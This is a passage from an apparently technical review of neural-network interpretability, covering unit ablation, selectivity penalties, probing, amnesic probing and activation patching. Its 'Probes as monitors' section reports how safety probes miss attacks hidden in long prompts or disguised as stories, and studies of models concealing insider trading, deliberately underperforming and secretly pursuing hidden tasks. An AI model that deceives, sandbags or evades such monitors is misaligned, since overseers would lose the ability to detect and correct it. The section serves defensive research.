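However, Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues also computed the correlation layer by layer and still found no benefit from selectivity. The disagreement might also arise because they removed units one at a time for this comparison and used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks. Amjad and colleagues report that their layer-by-layer result was much less clear in networks with batch normalisation and in networks with sigmoid activation functions.

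### Ablations in language networks

Two studies of language networks are often cited on opposite sides of this debate, but neither tests exactly what it is cited for. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from the activity of neurons in a translation network, and ranked the neurons by the weight the classifier gave them. They made a second ranking without using grammatical properties, by training several copies of the network and measuring how closely each neuron's activity matched that of a neuron in another copy.

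Zeroing the top 50 neurons in the second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in order of their grammatical weight did an intermediate amount of damage. Dalvi and colleagues compared grammatical neurons with a set they had identified as unimportant, not with random neurons, so this is only weak evidence that selectivity for grammar identifies the neurons a translation model needs. Agreement between copies, which ignores what a neuron responds to, was better at identifying them.

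The other study concerns the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in a network trained on product reviews. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) fitted classifiers to the network's 4,096 units, with and without the sentiment unit.

| Units available to the classifier | Short film reviews (SST) | Full-length film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
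| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit made almost no difference. On the short reviews, most random sets of 100 units beat the sentiment unit alone. Radford and colleagues left open where the information is, and these results show that much of it is also in other units.

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the inputs of a separate classifier and then retrained the classifier, so it could learn to rely on other units. They did not remove the unit from the running network and check whether the text it generated changed, so their experiment does not show whether the network uses the unit. Their result shows what someone can read from the activations, which is closer to probing than to the ablations of image networks.

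### Training networks to be less selective

All of these ablations are limited because they remove a unit after training, when the other units have already adjusted to it. If the network then fails, we learn that this network needed the unit, but not whether training could have produced an equally good network without any such units. If it doesn't fail, other units may carry the same information.

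Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its loss, and they added a second term to the usual one:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean SI

Cross-entropy is the standard error score for classification, and it is low when the network gives a high probability to the right class. The mean SI is an average over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, which has to be class-selective for the network to classify images. The researcher chooses α, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. At −1, a network with a mean SI of 0.35 has 0.35 added to its loss, which training can reduce by making the units less selective. A positive α rewards selectivity instead.

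They trained 20 networks from different random starts at each setting, but only five for ResNet50, the largest model. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Network and images | Mean SI | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | reduced | rose by over 1% |
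| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | fell by about 1% |

The networks had learned more selectivity than good performance required, and in two cases the excess harmed performance. However, ResNet18 began to lose accuracy once its mean selectivity index fell below about 0.10.

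Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. In ResNet18, accuracy dropped significantly even at the smallest reward tested, an α of 0.1, and fell to about 25% by an α of 5. At an α of 0.7, accuracy had already dropped, but most units were still active for at least 80% of images. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the reward produces units that are silent for nearly all images, which would have a high SI but be of little use.

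### Had the selectivity only moved?

A network could satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity, by moving it from single units to combinations of units. In the earlier three-unit example, unit A has an SI of 0.11 and unit B has an SI of 0, but A − B is 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, so its SI is 1. If training under the penalty only spreads selectivity over combinations like this, the next layer can still use it, and the experiment has shown only that selectivity does not have to be in single units.

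Leavitt and Morcos made two checks. The first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares the activations of two networks while ignoring how the units are mixed or scaled. If the penalty had only remixed the units, a penalised network and an ordinary one should be about as similar as two penalised networks with different random starts. In ResNet18, the penalised and ordinary networks were less similar than that at every penalty except the weakest, and the difference grew with the penalty. So the penalty changed more than the mixing, though this check can't show that selectivity was what changed.

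In a second, more direct check, they searched each layer for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, though it stayed above the selectivity of single units, as expected. In the last two convolutional layers it barely fell, which is not surprising, because the output layer must compute a separate score for each class from what these layers provide. Selectivity really had fallen in most of the network, then, but near the output much of it remained in combinations of units.

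A network can also lower a unit's SI without removing any information, by adding a constant to the unit's activation. To guard against quirks of the index, Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a penalty on d′, which measures how far apart the responses to different classes are relative to their spread. Adding a constant does not change d′, and the results were similar.

Units with little selectivity can still support a classifier. Amjad and colleagues give a minimal example with two classes and two units, each either on or off. An image belongs to the first class when exactly one unit is on, and to the second when both are on or both are off. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on for half of the images in each class and so has an SI of 0, but the two units together determine the class exactly.

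### Not required, but possibly in use

These results are compatible with the damage that Zhou and colleagues found. Removing a network's bed unit can stop it from recognising many bedrooms, even though another network, trained under the penalty, can recognise bedrooms just as well without a bed unit. Retraining tests whether image classification requires selective units in general, and in the networks and datasets tested so far it requires very few outside the output layer. Retraining cannot establish whether a particular network uses a particular selective unit, because it produces a different network.

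The retraining experiment also concerns selectivity for the task's own classes, and a network that can do without "ski resort" units may still need units for snow or edges. A snow unit that is active for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins has low class selectivity, so the penalty would hardly affect it. Bau and colleagues found that the units closest to a human concept tended to be important for many classes, while units important for one class or none were harder to interpret. Morcos and colleagues state that they didn't measure selectivity for features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Jumpei Ukita in which removing units tuned to edge orientation did more harm than removing untuned ones.

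### Selective units early in training

If networks do as well or better with less class selectivity, why do they learn it? In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet50 over 90 epochs (passes over the training images) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell back over the next few epochs in the early and middle parts of the network, but stayed high in the last part.

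They also ablated units at different points in training. In the early and middle parts of the network, removing the most selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later, though one of the three blocks of layers showed this less clearly. Even in those first epochs, removing random units did more harm than removing selective ones. In the last part of the network, selective units were more important throughout training, as expected so close to the output.

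The stronger evidence comes from Leavitt and Morcos's selectivity penalty, which Ranadive and colleagues applied to the early and middle parts of the network at 20 times the basic strength. Networks penalized from the start ended with clearly lower accuracy. Those penalized only from some point between the end of the first epoch and the fifth did almost as well as networks with no penalty. When the penalty was applied from the start but removed after a few epochs, the network recovered slowly, over 20 or more epochs.

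Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are left over from a short period when they were useful. They suggest that a network is nearly linear at the start of training, and that selective units in early layers therefore give later layers a crude shortcut to the answer. As evidence, they found that activations in early and late layers were much more similar in the first epochs than afterwards.

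Another possible explanation is that a strong extra term in the loss disrupts the first epoch for reasons that have little to do with what selective units contribute. At the basic strength, a penalty from the start made little difference, and rewarding selectivity in the early epochs did not help either. Leavitt and Morcos had also tried introducing their penalty gradually over the first epochs, and their results hardly changed. The timing effect seems real for strong penalties, but it is still unclear whether the network depends on the selective units themselves in that first epoch.

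### Repairing a radar model

The studies so far examine what happens when selective units are removed or discouraged. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, asked whether selective neurons are the right ones to repair. Radar images of the Earth contain speckle, a grainy noise caused by interference between echoes. The model they studied, SARMAE, learned from about a million radar images to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and speckle makes it less accurate. Artificial scenes let them run the model on clean and speckled versions of the same scene and measure exactly how much the noise reduced its accuracy.

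Singh and Krishna found 38 neurons that responded selectively to speckle, 36 of which still did so when the model saw only part of the image. Restoring these 36 neurons to their clean-run activations did not undo the effects of speckle. When the activations were copied into the noisy run, reconstruction became slightly worse, with −2.5% of the loss recovered.

They then used a different rule to choose 64 of the 3,072 neurons in the model's first such layer. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its clean and noisy activations by the gradient of the reconstruction score. This product estimates how much restoring the neuron would improve the score. On scenes not used to choose the neurons, restoring these 64 recovered 44.1% of the loss. In a separate comparison, restoring the 64 neurons whose activations changed most under speckle recovered 29.1%, and restoring random sets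 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

The gain depended on the content of the activations, not just the size of the change. Clean activations from the right scene recovered 44.4%, but equally large changes taken from a different scene made reconstruction worse (−20.2% recovery). When Singh and Krishna restored the 64 neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained, so the recovery doesn't work by correcting the selective neurons later in the network.

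The 36 selective neurons are spread over many layers, so comparing them with 64 neurons in the most favourable layer is a little unfair. A follow-up compared equal numbers of neurons in deeper layers. The neurons chosen by gradient recovered 18.8% and the selective neurons −3.1%, so selectivity was a poor guide there too. The selective neurons mostly tracked the distribution of brightness values, which is useful for detecting speckle but carries little information about the scene underneath.

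The better choice of neurons also had limits. Singh and Krishna added speckle to real images from two radar satellites, and restoring the same 64 neurons recovered 28.0% and 35.0% of the loss on these images. When the task was to classify land cover instead of filling in patches, only restoring the whole first layer brought a clear gain; restoring the 64 neurons did not.

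## Probes that decode information the model may not use

The ablations above mostly tested single units. A property can also be spread over many units that are each only weakly selective, and researchers use a probe to look for it. For example, to test whether a layer of a language model carries information about a sentence's tense, they run the model on sentences labelled past or present and save the layer's activations. They then train a linear probe on these activations, keeping the model's weights fixed. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the sentence as past if the sum exceeds a threshold. Finally, the researchers score the probe on new sentences.

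If the probe is right 90% of the time when guessing would give 50%, the activations contain something that goes along with tense. Researchers commonly summarised such a result as "the model represents tense", and many went further. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a growing body of work that used probes to pinpoint the information a model relies on. But a high score has at least three possible explanations:

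- The model uses tense to produce its output.
- The activations carry tense, but the output doesn't depend on it.
- The probe learned the task itself. The activations might only identify the words, for example, and the probe might have memorised which words are past-tense verbs.

### What control tasks rule out

Hewitt and Liang designed their control task, which gives every word a fixed random tag, to test the last explanation. Their comparison of two layers of ELMo shows how selectivity can change a conclusion. The linear probe with a selectivity of 26.0 points read parts of speech from the first layer with 97.2% accuracy. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate, at 96.6%, but it scored only 65.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was higher, at 96.6 − 65.2 = 31.4 points. The first layer may have been more accurate only because it makes individual words easier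 to recognise.

The control also helps researchers choose a probe. Shrinking a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points while lowering its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

High probe selectivity is evidence against memorisation by the probe, but it can't show whether the model uses the decoded property, because the calculation doesn't include the model's output.

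Low probe selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Success on random tags isn't due to the probe alone, because the activations identify the words. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag.

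A good control therefore has to match the shortcut that a particular probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

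### Information the task did not need

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether networks carry information that is useless for their task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then used probes to decode tense from both groups of networks, using sentences in either tense.

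For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% accurate after ordinary training. Results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. A probe's accuracy is therefore little evidence of whether the training task required the property.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the same type of network started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But past-tense training and ordinary training still gave nearly equal scores (63.1% and 63.8%).

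In a simpler experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the comparison, but a probe could detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information more easily when they have spare capacity.

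This design requires training a new network for every property. To find out what an existing model uses, researchers have to change its activations.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* removes a property from a model's activations and measures how much worse the model becomes at its task. The removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), takes the first three of these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
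2. Subtract from each activation vector everything that lies along the directions this classifier reads, so that it can no longer tell the labels apart.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the model's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

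Any large change to the activations could lower the model's accuracy, so researchers run a control that removes the same number of random directions. In a second control, they supply the property's correct label alongside the altered activations and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing information about that property is enough to explain the drop.

The experiment used BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

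| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
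| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. A probe identifies them far more accurately than chance, and removing this information does not hurt the model's performance. However, the information was removed at the last layer, and the paper suggests that earlier layers may already have used it.

The paper also reports almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance (about 0.09, p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a correlation would have to be near 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor way to compare properties, because 93.5% is unimpressive when always guessing the same label scores 86.1%. If we subtract the guessing score from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the damage from removing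 each property rises to about 0.77. That figure may be inflated, because INLP removes more directions for properties with more labels.

### Removing the wrong thing

Using a probe to remove a concept is reliable only if the probe relies on that concept's features alone. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can give weight to features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated features too.

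Suppose, for example, that a network represents each person with two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. It outputs "surgeon" if the first is positive and ignores the second. Because the two are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender learns the direction (0.6, 0.8), which includes some profession. Two surgeons, (1, 2) and (1, −2), differ only in gender. Removing the probe's direction turns them into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The network now outputs "surgeon" only for the second, so its output depends on gender, which it didn't before the removal.

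Kumar and colleagues found the same kind of damage in trained models. They built a classifier that judged whether two sentences contradict each other but did not use negation words such as "never" as a clue. Removing negation with INLP should therefore have changed nothing, but it reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation. Removing random directions wouldn't expose the mistake, because the directions that INLP removed did matter to the task.

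INLP can also remove too much. For grammatical relations, it removed up to 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the difference between that label's average activation and the average for the rest. LEACE provably leaves no linear information about the property. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each removal.

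| Property | INLP | Random removal, as many directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. With the gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing the same number of random directions, which left accuracy above 93%. These results support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but not the original effect size. Removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, although a linear probe is close to guessing after all three.

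### Complete or selective

A removal that does little damage might be precise, or it might have left part of the property in place. Canby and colleagues scored interventions on BERT from 0 to 1 for completeness (how fully they changed the target property) and selectivity (how little they changed other properties), using sentences with phrases like "the boy with the keys". They trained the probes used for scoring on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers (singular or plural) were unrelated, so that the probes would not confuse one noun with the other.

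In the last layer, INLP had an intervention selectivity of 0.78 but a completeness of only 0.33. FGSM, which adjusts the activations until a probe with a hidden layer changes its answer, had a completeness of 0.89 but a selectivity of only 0.40. AlterRep did best overall, with a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. It uses the same classifiers as INLP, but while INLP tries to erase the difference between singular and plural subjects, AlterRep moves the activations to the other side of each classifier's boundary, so that a singular subject reads as plural. These scores are from each method's best setting. Making an edit stronger eventually lowered its selectivity.

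Removal may score low on completeness partly because of how completeness is measured. The subject of every English sentence is either singular or plural, so the probes used for the measurement were never trained on activations like those that removal produces. Replacing one value with the other avoids this problem because the resulting activations resemble those of a real sentence.

AlterRep also had the largest effect on BERT's behaviour. BERT normally prefers the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero in most settings. This is much better evidence that BERT uses the subject's number than a probe's accuracy, though an intervention selectivity of 0.72 means the edit also changed the reading of the other noun. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear methods such as FGSM had the best combined scores, so no single method is best for the whole model. A newer method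 in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reached perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, with a better combined score than AlterRep and FGSM on nearly every test.

### Probes against ablation in image networks

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probes and ablation in four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class and layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by two measures, response selectivity (here the difference between a unit's average activation for the class and for other classes) and average activation over all images. They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

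The groups of units that supported the best probes overlapped only weakly with the groups whose removal did the most damage. Probes for a class worked well on units that responded strongly to that class, and also on units that responded much more to other classes. Removing the units that preferred other classes had no effect on recognition of the class. In all four networks, removing the group with high selectivity and high activity did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Selectivity and activity together predicted damage better than selectivity alone, most clearly in AlexNet and VGG16. In the other two networks, several other groups also mattered.

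Zero ablation probably accounts for some of this pattern. A unit that prefers other classes is nearly inactive when the input is a bookcase. A probe can use that inactivity as evidence of the class, but setting the unit to zero changes almost nothing. Setting a very active unit to zero is a large change, and may do harm by producing activations that never occurred in training. The study shows that a good probe doesn't identify the units whose removal matters, but mean or resample ablation might have shown a smaller effect of activity level.

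### Probes as monitors

A probe that reads a direction the model doesn't use can still be useful. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks needs a reliable warning, whether or not the model uses the signal. Probes also need little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed for this purpose. The best ones had error rates comparable to those of a language model reading the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed monitors now running on Gemini.

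The signal still has to be detectable when the inputs change. A standard linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts but 99.13% of attacks hidden in very long ones. It was trained only on short prompts, and averaging over a long prompt dilutes a brief harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless words. Kramár and colleagues replaced the overall average with the highest score over any short stretch of text. Their chosen probe, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long attacks. It still missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

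Probes for deception have a similar weakness. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.874 when the model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when it concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on the new examples scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the model's activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

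Yoo and Skapars then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions, chosen with the help of labelled examples from the new data. Trained on role-play alone, the restricted probe reached 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on underperformance. This helps explain the failure but doesn't offer a practical fix, because a monitor in use would not have those labels. When a language model chose the directions using only descriptions of the role-play data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

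One response is to use several probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They recommend that organisations decide which types of deception concern them and match their probes to those types.

Much more varied training data seems to work better than that advice suggests. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task alongside the one the user had set. After each step, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything unrequested, and compared the probe's scores for the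 answers "yes" and "no". The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The best language models reading the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%, but they did not see the agents' reasoning, which might have helped them. The most powerful probe was a small neural network that read several layers and many words at once, so these results provide little evidence about simple linear probes.

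In another test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, so the text alone could not separate them. With a threshold set on the training data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in this setting.

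## Activation patching: claims about location and the subspace illusion

Probes can't show which parts of a language model produce a behaviour, so researchers turned to activation patching, which became the standard causal method for finding them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the version that aims to restore the answer to a clean prompt. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the corrupted run uses one such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted run, but with one component's activation copied in from the clean run.

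To measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" back towards "Paris", researchers often use logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference here is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and the effect of a patch is the fraction of the lost difference that it recovers:

recovered fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

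Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it to 0.5 recovers (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, and the model prefers "Paris". A patch that raises it to −0.9 recovers 2.1 / 7 = 0.3, but the model still answers "Rome". A patch that lowers it to −3.7 has a recovered fraction of −0.1, so the patched component pushes against the right answer. The fractions for different components don't have to add up to 1. If patching either of two components alone restores the full logit difference, both score 1.

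Maps of these fractions across a whole model led to claims about where a behaviour happens.

### Tracing facts and editing them

GPT models process a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and its MLP to a running total called the residual stream. The MLP is a small network that, unlike the heads, works on one token at a time.

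Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they corrupted the run by adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle". They then restored the clean state at one token and one layer and measured the probability of "Seattle".

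Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, about 47% of the loss. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

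Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a value when given a key:

1. The key k is the MLP's average internal activation at the end of the subject's name, over a set of short texts.
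2. An optimiser finds a value v that would make the model give the new answer if the MLP produced it, while changing the model's general description of the subject as little as possible.
3. ROME replaces W with W + (v − Wk)uᵀ. The row vector uᵀ gives 1 when multiplied by k and stays as close to 0 as possible for other keys.

For the edited subject, the new matrix outputs Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended, and for most other subjects its output is nearly unchanged.

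In 7,500 tests, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to replace a true answer with a false one. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for example, the model wrote about him as a physician but still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy.

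The edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, where the tracing effects were also strong. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

### The best layer to edit

This confirmation compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the result held for individual facts. If tracing locates one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, an edit at layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

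They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They then edited each fact with ROME at nine layers and scored each edit by dividing the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest increase possible. For instance, an edit that raises the probability from 2% to 95% gains 93 of the 98 possible points and scores 0.95.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing methods that change layers 4 to 9 could still overwrite them.

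The ROME result calls for some caution because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor results at the last layer. But the finding doesn't depend on ROME alone. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was artificial and closely resembled tracing itself: the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy subject.

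Hase and colleagues argue that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing tests which states carry information about the fact as the model processes a prompt, while editing tests where a change can override the model's answer. A change to one layer may be able to override what five or ten other layers have contributed. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer held the fact. Hase and colleagues do not conclude that tracing is useless. It drew attention to the MLPs at the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens.

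### A circuit for choosing the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to explain a behaviour from input to output. GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

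The model gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. The average logit difference is 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

Ordinary patching can't tell whether a head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which replaces a head's activation only where it feeds into a chosen later component. The replacements came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. Working backwards from the output, they found three main steps:

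- Three name mover heads look back at "Mary" from the end of the prompt and copy the name to the output. In a separate test they copied more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the name movers' attention away from "John", mostly by passing on the position of the first "John".
- Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has already occurred.

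The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It includes two negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and eight backup heads, which take over when the name movers are ablated.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every attention head outside it with that head's average on the three-name sentences. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance. They left the MLPs running throughout, so this is an account of the attention heads only.

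The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing a set of heads should affect the circuit and the whole model equally. This was roughly true for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets with the largest gap found some where the circuit's logit difference and the model's were 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something the model uses when certain heads are removed.

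A third kind of evidence came from a prediction about new sentences. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. As they admit, someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

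The task is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it to study why GPT-2 small gets some of the sentences wrong.

### How corruption and metric change the map

Meng and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise and measured probability, while Wang and colleagues swapped names and relied mainly on the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter by repeating parts of both studies with different settings.

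Researchers tested facts in GPT-2 XL by either adding noise to the subject or replacing it with a similar one, such as "the Colosseum" for "the Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effect of restoring MLP activations peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was only a fifth to a half as high and hardly stood out.

The metric changed which tokens looked important. With replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total by logit difference. The focus on the last token in causal tracing therefore depends partly on measuring effects by probability.

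Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that this usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, and up to 75% higher in the original setting. The layers may work together, in which case the result describes the whole group and not the layer at its centre.

On the name task, they corrupted the second "John" and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

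| Corruption and metric | Name movers found | S-inhibition heads found | Negative name movers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Replacement, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
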